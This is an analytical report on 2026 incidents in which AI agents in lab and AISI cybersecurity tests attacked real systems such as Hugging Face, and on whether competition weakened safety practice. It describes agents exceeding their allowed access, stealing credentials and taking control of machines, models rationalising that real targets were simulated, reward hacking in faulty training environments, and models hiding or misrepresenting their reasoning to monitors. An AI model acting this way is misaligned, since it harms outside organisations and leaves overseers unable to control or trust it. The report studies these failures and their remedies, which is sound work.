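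The notice mentioned neither the sighting in May nor the alert of 27 June. OpenAI may not yet have connected them to the attack. Two days after the notice, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in two documents that judged the early signs differently. It admitted fault in the summary for general readers, which says some of the signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says only that they "could have", which means an earlier response was possible.

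### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's account contains nothing like the advice of 27 June. It describes no alert that staff received and set aside, because nobody was watching closely enough to receive one. Anthropic says that it and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and that neither knew it was open. It lists several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every path to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's September assessment, which was long enough for someone to notice.

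Anthropic acted faster once it began its review. It identified three incidents within a day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach by then had not noticed anything, so Anthropic might have kept these cases secret more easily than OpenAI could have. This makes its decision to publish better evidence of openness.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the first review had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

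Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had judged the incidents an operational failure because the models appeared to believe that the real systems they attacked were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to publish quickly.

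The July explanation was better for a company that sells models, since customers can forgive a misconfigured test more easily than a reckless product. Anthropic corrected it about two months before its stock-market listing, which counts in its favour, though METR was about to examine the same transcripts and might well have reached the same conclusion. There was still an operational failure, as Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

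Meta has said much less. It blamed a configuration error by Irregular and promised a report, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Irregular, which had told Meta about the incident, said it involved no escape and no sophisticated attack. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* noted in August that Meta had not named the affected company or disclosed whether any data was exposed. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester asked how Meta decides to authorise tests with weakened safeguards, which a contractor's error cannot explain. Someone at Meta presumably approved this test, and either checked Irregular's work or relied on Irregular to get it right.

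### The same failure at an institute with nothing to sell

AISI's case is the best available test of whether such failures require a profit motive. Its agents took unauthorised actions between 25 and 28 July, so it was still running loosely monitored tests on the open internet four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its own agents had done.

| Organisation | Earliest known case | How it came to light | First public disclosure |
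|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | Security alert, 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | January | Review of old transcripts, from 23 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Not stated in August | Notice from Irregular | Early August |
| AISI | 25 July | Security alert, 28 July | 4 August |

AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means to restrict access in this one. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. In some runs it also set up the task wrongly, and the agent acted as if no permitted solution existed. These are familiar mistakes, and AISI made them with no revenue at stake.

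One reply is that AISI was testing models made by companies under commercial pressure. Country News notes that AISI receives the models under voluntary agreements with the labs. If those companies trained their models too hastily, they passed the danger on to AISI. AISI's figures give this some support, because the risk clearly depended on the model. In the same test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, while GPT‑5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

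But the reply explains only the agents' behaviour. AISI itself chose the open connection and the lack of a monitor. A launch deadline does not seem to have forced these choices, since the exercise compared a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models, and AISI mentions no lab that was waiting for the result. The labs' rapid progress is a weak excuse for AISI in particular, even if it made a sensible judgment go out of date, because measuring that progress is AISI's job and few organisations knew more about it.

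The case therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen without a profit motive, but it can't rule out that profit played a part at OpenAI.

AISI also responded differently. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering the activity, whereas OpenAI's staff let a run continue on 27 June. The comparison is not quite fair, because AISI's staff had found an agent acting against real people on the internet and knew what had happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff saw strange activity inside their own network at a time when nobody had heard of such an attack. If AISI had received a similar alert in June, it might also have let the run continue.

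All three organisations also protected themselves better than they protected strangers. AISI kept its agents away from its other systems but left the internet open to them. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or its customers' data. The alerts that OpenAI's staff received came from tools that guarded OpenAI's network. A company has a financial reason to put itself first, but AISI is a public body and did the same, which suggests a simpler cause as well. People responsible for security think first about what an intruder could steal from them, and a test full of invented companies contains nothing worth stealing.

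### The charge of negligence

Many security practitioners think the labs neglected the basics, so they see no need for a theory of motive. Jake Williams, an expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argues that in early July OpenAI's security team knew agents had been attacking a particular service but did not add enough monitoring to detect the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thought OpenAI's report made the company look worse because it revealed so many missing controls.

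Negligence roughly means taking less care than a reasonable person would have in the same position, so it depends on what that person could have foreseen. Before May, OpenAI could plausibly say that nobody expected separate agents to find one another and cooperate, but it could no longer say so by 7 July, so Williams is right to concentrate on the restart. However, he is applying the standards of his profession, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent.

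In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) argues that the incidents happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted the people overseeing them. He says long-standing security standards would have prevented the failures. On this view, it hardly matters whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's abilities, since a badly secured test is dangerous either way.

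Thallam's argument fits the Anthropic and Meta incidents very well. Their models needed no special skill to reach the internet, because someone had left access open. The argument is harder to apply to OpenAI, whose agents found flaws unknown to the software's maker, which staff could not have located with a checklist. But it is ordinary security practice to expect some software to fail and to put independent barriers behind it. OpenAI had let many separate test runs share one login for the service, the kind of shortcut that such practice forbids. It removed the shared login from new runs only after the compromise in July.

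In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't excuse the labs' lapses in basic security in 2026.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI will change society gradually like earlier technologies, accept parts of both views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But they deny that controlling agents is just a matter of applying thirty-year-old security methods, and they expect control to remain possible only if companies invest in better ones. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

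Their position fits the evidence best. It separates the failures of 2026, which existing methods could have stopped, from future failures that those methods may not stop. It also leaves open the question of motive. They blame the neglect on a "move fast and break things" attitude, which they want to change through standards for how labs are organised. If they are right about that attitude, negligence and haste are parts of the same explanation.

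### Whether haste caused the neglect

The best direct evidence of haste is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which reports that by spring the company was producing training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than its systems could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings that turned out to be correct. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It suspected that the remaining faults had contributed to the incidents.

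Critics would expect hurried production to lead to poor checking, as it did here, but it is uncertain whether the poor checking made the models behave badly. When Anthropic investigated further for its September assessment, it found no single root cause for the models' biased reasoning. The bias did not increase during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly teaching it. The faulty environments may still have made the models more reckless. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating, and the model became willing to attack simulated companies to complete a task.

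The month-long freeze is also evidence that Anthropic could slow down when it saw a problem. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating. From April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. A company that always put revenue first would not have done this while launching Mythos Preview and preparing to go public. Anthropic admits that this campaign overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The campaign focused on systems holding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customer data, whose loss would have hurt Anthropic itself.

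The missing precautions differed in how much they would have hindered the labs' work, which offers another clue to the labs' priorities. OpenAI says its old network controls balanced "security and utility" because some research needed web access or software packages, and tightening those controls did slow its researchers. Other precautions would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic could have added a sentence to its instructions telling the model which systems it was allowed to attack. Someone at OpenAI could have told the leaders handling the July response what responders had learned in June.

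Leaving out a safeguard as small as a single sentence saves a lab almost nothing, so the absence of such safeguards is strong evidence that labs did not deliberately trade safety for money. It is much weaker evidence against haste, because people in a hurry forget small things. To tell haste from ordinary inattention, we would want to know how many evaluations each security engineer was responsible for, whether that number was rising, and whether anyone asked for more time and was refused.

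Haste can't fully explain what happened at AISI or Anthropic. AISI had no product to ship and still left a risky practice in place, and Anthropic's oldest known case dates from January, before the rush that followed Mythos Preview. All the organisations assumed that a test was safe because its targets were invented. That assumption was reasonable when models were weak but became dangerous as they improved, and organisations busy improving or testing them were slow to notice. Commercial pressure probably sped up this change and left less time to notice it, but it did not create the assumption.

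### What the outside investigators could not examine

Nobody independent has published an account of why OpenAI's staff made these decisions. METR and Redwood Research came closest, but OpenAI decided what they could investigate. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which included the alert of 27 June and the restart but excluded the warning signs in May and the detection on 19 July. Their task was to study how the agents behaved, not how the staff did. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation among the excluded subjects. Almost all the transcripts the team reviewed came from 7 July or later.

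The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they mark. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

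OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the team back twice and giving it more data after the team pointed out gaps. But the arrangement could only answer questions about the agents. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims, so almost all of the chronology of staff decisions is OpenAI's unverified account. That account was also incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in mid-September that many other cases involving OpenAI's agents had come to light over the previous two weeks, including an attack on a software repository.

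Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Employees' accounts matter most for questions of motive, because transcripts record what a model did but not why people left it unsupervised. According to The Decoder, METR has also called for deeper access in future investigations, including permission to search training data for similar incidents. Such searches would help establish how early a lab could have noticed a problem, but not what its managers said once they noticed it.

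The labs' own reports were unlikely to fill the gap. Anthropic wrote its July account as a "blameless postmortem", an engineering custom of describing what failed without accusing individuals. This encourages honesty about mistakes but tends to leave out who made a decision and what pressure they were under. OpenAI's outside experts worked partly for its lawyers, which often lets a company claim legal privilege over their findings. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs.

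The most useful unpublished records include the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June, anything the team that noticed the problem in May wrote to its managers, and the approval for the restart on 7 July. They also include the reported warning to OpenAI that its training methods could lead to a hacking incident, and the correspondence in which Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. If someone wrote on 27 June that stopping would delay a product, that would be the first direct evidence from inside the company for the commercial explanation. If they wrote that hacking tests always set off alarms, the staff were probably just careless.

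## Whether competition has weakened safety practice more widely

The evidence on whether labs have become less careful outside cybersecurity is mixed. They have weakened some of their written promises since 2023, but they disclose more about risk than they used to, and in the second half of 2026 they delayed or restricted several models. If labs have become less careful generally, the haste behind the cybersecurity incidents was probably part of that habit, and competition is a more plausible cause than if the failure was limited to cybersecurity.

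### What companies and universities publish

Counting labs' papers is one way to see what they care about. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms of released products, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After dividing the credit for papers with authors at several institutions, they found matches in 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (about 4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic ones (about 6%).

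Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' research. But universities don't sell these models and still reached only 6%, so most of the neglect probably has another cause. The study suggests two: outside researchers can't see how people use the products, and concern about catastrophic risk has drawn both companies and universities towards studying the model itself.

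The breakdown by subject is somewhat better evidence of commercial influence. About 1.6% of company papers were on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, compared with 0.8% of university papers. Without that subject, the gap widens to roughly 3% for companies against 5% for universities. Customers who buy coding tools care a lot about errors and have less reason to ask for research on misinformation. But neither group published anything on whether chatbots are addictive, so commercial motives can't fully explain that omission either.

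Publication counts are a poor measure of safety effort. Strauss and colleagues left out the system or model cards that labs publish with new models, and could not count work that labs kept private. They note that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because it was withholding results from competitors. Their figures do not reveal whether a lab stopped doing safety research or only stopped publishing it. On the broader measure, 16% of companies' papers were on safety or reliability, compared with 12% of universities' papers. The 4% figure also combines more than five years of papers, so it can't show whether anything got worse during that time.

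### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks, in which developers set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, are better evidence of a trend because labs date each version and often explain what they changed.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits the company to stopping alone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that month that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping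 training while competitors pressed ahead. That October, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed it among Anthropic's failings (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

OpenAI put a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since certain protections do little good unless everyone has them.

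All three companies argue that a precaution achieves little if a careless rival creates the same danger anyway. That is correct for some risks. If anyone can download a model that helps people make a weapon, a filter on a different company's model protects fewer people. But the argument doesn't cover accidents a lab could have prevented by itself, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Such clauses also give the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards, because a lab that promises only to stay safer than its worst rival can relax its precautions each time that rival does.

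This is the most direct evidence that competition has affected safety policy, because the companies themselves give rivals' behaviour as a reason to relax their commitments. But it is evidence only about what companies promise, and competition has not pushed every promise in the same direction. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in the same April 2025 revision, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Companies' conduct has not always matched their promises either. Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, months after dropping its commitment to do so.

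Competition can also make a refusal less effective, even if the company that refuses doesn't change its mind. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that after Anthropic rejected the US military's terms, the military decided to cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. An executive who saw this would reasonably conclude that the next refusal might lose the company a customer and prevent very little.

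### Testing time, late reports and scorecards

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be right. A computer can run a thousand standard questions overnight, but people looking for unexpected behaviour still need time to think of new tests.

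Some safety reports also came late that year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card only weeks later, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July without one. Journalists noticed these cases, but they are little evidence about 2026, when Anthropic published hundreds of pages on Mythos Preview and a 186-page risk report in August. A long report isn't necessarily thorough, but it gives outsiders more to check. To find out whether testing became shorter, we would need to know how many days and testers each release had, and what they tested.

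The best-known scorecard of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains, but that companies had reversed earlier bans on military use and other red lines. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the review found that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". Axios reported that an earlier edition found a widening gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the other companies. In that edition, Meta and xAI had risk frameworks but had shown no more than minimal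 investment in safety research.

If competition were the main cause of poor safety practice, we might expect the companies under the greatest pressure to score worst. The gap in scores between the leading labs and those behind them partly fits this, since a company that is behind has no lead to give it time for caution. But the gap fits equally well with the theory that the leading labs happened to employ more people who worry about safety, including several of their founders.

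Another scorecard produced almost the opposite ranking. Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. According to a summary by the design company ZURB, OpenAI came first with only 3 out of 5, largely because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta came last. The two indexes measure different things, and both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A lab with a good private plan would still score badly with Guidelight. Its lawyers might advise keeping the plan private, because breaking a very specific promise can lead to a claim of deceptive marketing, according to a lawyer quoted in the same summary. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspects instead that labs without public plans are improvising.

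### Models running inside the labs

Most safety frameworks began as rules for releasing models to the public. But a lab can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the safeguards that customers see may not apply to this internal use.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned reporters about this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan said models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that labs had not deployed internal safeguards. He thought that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name one. He also doubted that the evaluations labs publish before a release reflect how they had been using the model.

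Chan and Manning know the labs fairly well. The day before the briefing, they published a paper on automated AI research with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a founder of Anthropic. But they gave no figure for how often labs run models this way. Their warning also covers both hacking tests and employees' ordinary use of models. Evaluators have a good reason to remove filters during a hacking test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this standard, but that reason does not apply to ordinary work.

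Anthropic's disclosures show that the second practice is a concern. Its August 2026 risk report describes an instance in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also said that employees used Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

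Calvin also makes the related complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this second document contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework, too, on grounds of flexibility.

*Scoop*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026), found that by November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared that executives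 would choose profits over safety.

This testimony from inside the companies is unusually broad, but it concerns a decision that staff feared executives would make in the future. Mills does not describe a case in which executives had already released a model over such objections. The sources are also anonymous, and staff who were content had less reason to talk to a reporter. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

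Both companies are discussing a proposal to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would prevent outsiders from misusing the models, but it would also let a lab use its best model to build the next one without rivals seeing it, so a company that cared only about winning might make the same choice. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and most of the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

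### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside testing has expanded. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an assessment of whether the company's models might take harmful actions of their own accord, with an independent review by METR. Between February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies, which METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version.

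METR published its fullest assessment of Anthropic's safety case on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

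If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, it will grow as they improve, even if Anthropic's practices stay the same. The review covers one company at one time, so it does not show that those practices had deteriorated. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

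In the same month Anthropic gave METR much better access. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis. The arrangement soon led to a disagreement. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

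Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, however, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing material that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may be a sensible precaution, since faster rivals could make everyone less safe, but they also protect Anthropic's lead. Either way, competition stopped the public from checking a conclusion about safety.

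Some critics think the arrangement is too weak to matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is understaffed, is socially too close to the labs and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, because METR can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic stop anything. The suggestion that METR isn't independent is harder to reconcile with what it has published, which includes several findings that would have been unwelcome to Anthropic shortly before its stock-market listing.

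Cotra (2026), of METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. More outside testing is progress, but the number of reviews can therefore rise without making anyone much surer that the models are safe.

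### Delayed and restricted releases

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest example of a lab holding back a commercial product. In August the company slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and introduced new safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the labs had swapped their usual roles. In the same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Late in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the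 second time in three months.

A lab completely controlled by competition would not have delayed Astra while its main rival kept selling. But OpenAI had just had a very public accident. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely. The delay shows that an accident can overcome competitive pressure for a while, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated Astra if the July tests had gone smoothly.

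The US government prompted some of these decisions, so the resulting restrictions are not evidence of the companies' own caution. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT‑5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the government, which wanted to assess the model. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

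Amodei's examples of costly safety work include one from outside cybersecurity, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. These filters hinder some paying scientists, so they are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than withholding a hacking model. Anthropic says it adopted them after worrying results in its own trials and after blocking potential attempts at misuse. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions Amodei lists came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

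Customers also pressure labs to change their filters. Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos at the start of September partly because customers had complained that the first versions refused too many legitimate requests. It could have reduced those refusals by making the filter more precise, without reducing safety, or by weakening it. Comparing the share of harmful requests that got through before and after the update would show which it did.

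### Why the trend does not identify the cause

Competition, model capabilities and government attention all increased between 2023 and 2026, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects on safety practice.

Safety practice can look worse as models become more capable, even if nobody has become less careful. Suppose a lab doubles the number of people who review its tests while the number of dangerous things its models can do quadruples. Each danger then gets half as much attention, which a critic could see as falling standards, even though the lab is spending twice as much on safety. Competition may still be to blame if it led the lab to let capability grow so much faster than its staff, but staffing figures would not show that.

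California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so a company may now disclose more because it has to. The law also creates legal risk for the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to make each promise vaguer.

People inside the labs attribute the problem to competition. A researcher named Marks, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wrote in June that without global coordination companies would face hard safety decisions "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*). Like the July letter, such statements describe a general pressure and seldom identify a particular test that someone shortened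 because of it.

Comparing decisions that differ mainly in competitive pressure would provide better evidence. If a lab set a testing schedule and then shortened it in the week a rival announced a launch, while the model and the law stayed the same, competition would be the obvious explanation. Labs already have the planned and actual dates for each evaluation. A researcher could compare these with rivals' announcements over several years to see whether labs shortened testing more often after an announcement than at other times.

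## Changing incentives inside the labs

A lab can change who may halt a test, whom its safety staff report to, and how it treats employees who complain, all without a new law or its rivals' agreement. These reforms can limit the commercial and competitive pressure on the person who decides whether to run a risky test overnight, though they can't remove that pressure from the lab as a whole.

### Authority to stop a test

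An engineer on call has reasons to avoid stopping a run. If one alert in fifty is a real emergency, an engineer who stops the run every time will interrupt colleagues' work needlessly 49 times out of 50. Colleagues will notice the lost computing time, but not an accident that was prevented. The run may also belong to another team, which knows better whether the activity is normal. OpenAI's staff may have faced all of these pressures on 27 June, when they advised that a run could continue.

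Other hazardous industries give workers an explicit right to stop work. US offshore drilling rules require operators to let anyone on a platform stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and only a designated person can allow the work to resume. The US adopted these rules after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010, but workers on that rig already had stop-work authority under company policy. Nobody used it when a pressure test suggested that the well wasn't sealed, because the crew had accepted a harmless explanation for the reading.

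Toyota's factories rely less on one person's courage. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and doesn't have to prove that the problem is serious. If they haven't solved it by the end of that stage, the assembly line stops automatically.

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts works more like the cord, because staff must pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI is also building tools that halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

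On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents stole credentials and took full control of a machine in one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Under the new rule, staff would probably have had to pause something by about 13:00. But they connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so they might not have known what to pause. The tools for halting whole groups of evaluations would have helped with that.

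A fast agent can still do a lot in an hour. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's software service and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe problems.

The rule also depends on monitors detecting the danger and on staff rating it as severe. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in to its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be.

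Counting unnecessary pauses would better show whether staff feel free to stop a run. A lab that takes its rule seriously will sometimes halt harmless work. If it has received hundreds of severe alerts and never paused a run unnecessarily, either its engineers have exceptionally good judgment or they are still reluctant to stop runs.

### Whom safety staff answer to

A specific person also needs to be responsible for restarts, preferably someone who won't be blamed for the delay. OpenAI has promised to make clear who can approve a restart, but the new rule will achieve little if that person reports to the head of the product team waiting for the results.

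Banks have tried to solve this problem with a chief risk officer. US rules for the largest banks require this officer to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The officer's pay must also be consistent with giving an objective view of the bank's risks. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The bank had other serious problems, including bad bets on interest rates, and the vacancy made them easier to ignore.

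At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. It makes recommendations to executives, who decide whether to accept them. A committee of the board oversees the process, but it can only examine disagreements it knows about. OpenAI could send the committee every recommendation that executives reject, with their reasons. Executives could still overrule the group for a good reason, but they would have to explain the decision to people who don't work for them.

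Executive pay is harder to get right. In 2024, after hackers linked to China read US officials' email, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of its senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. This gave the executives a personal reason to spend money on security. But Microsoft's directors judge that performance, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the bonuses made customers safer.

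Basing safety bonuses on a number can be worse than leaving them to directors' judgment. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, told investors that 2010, the year the rig exploded, had been its best year ever for safety, and it paid executives bonuses on that basis. Its measures relied heavily on the rate of recorded injuries, which one catastrophic explosion barely changed.

Rewarding staff for a low number of incidents would be a similar mistake. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old transcripts, so a bonus for a clean record would have penalised the people who searched. A lab would do better to reward prompt reporting, or success in surprise drills in which a security team plants a fake breach and records who notices. OpenAI is adding tripwires and automated probes to test its controls, and the results could be used to set such rewards. Staff might still learn to recognise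 the drills and neglect everything else.

Computing power matters to researchers almost as much as pay. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act. The experience of Leike's team is a reason to want OpenAI to state how much, and to let an outsider check the figure.

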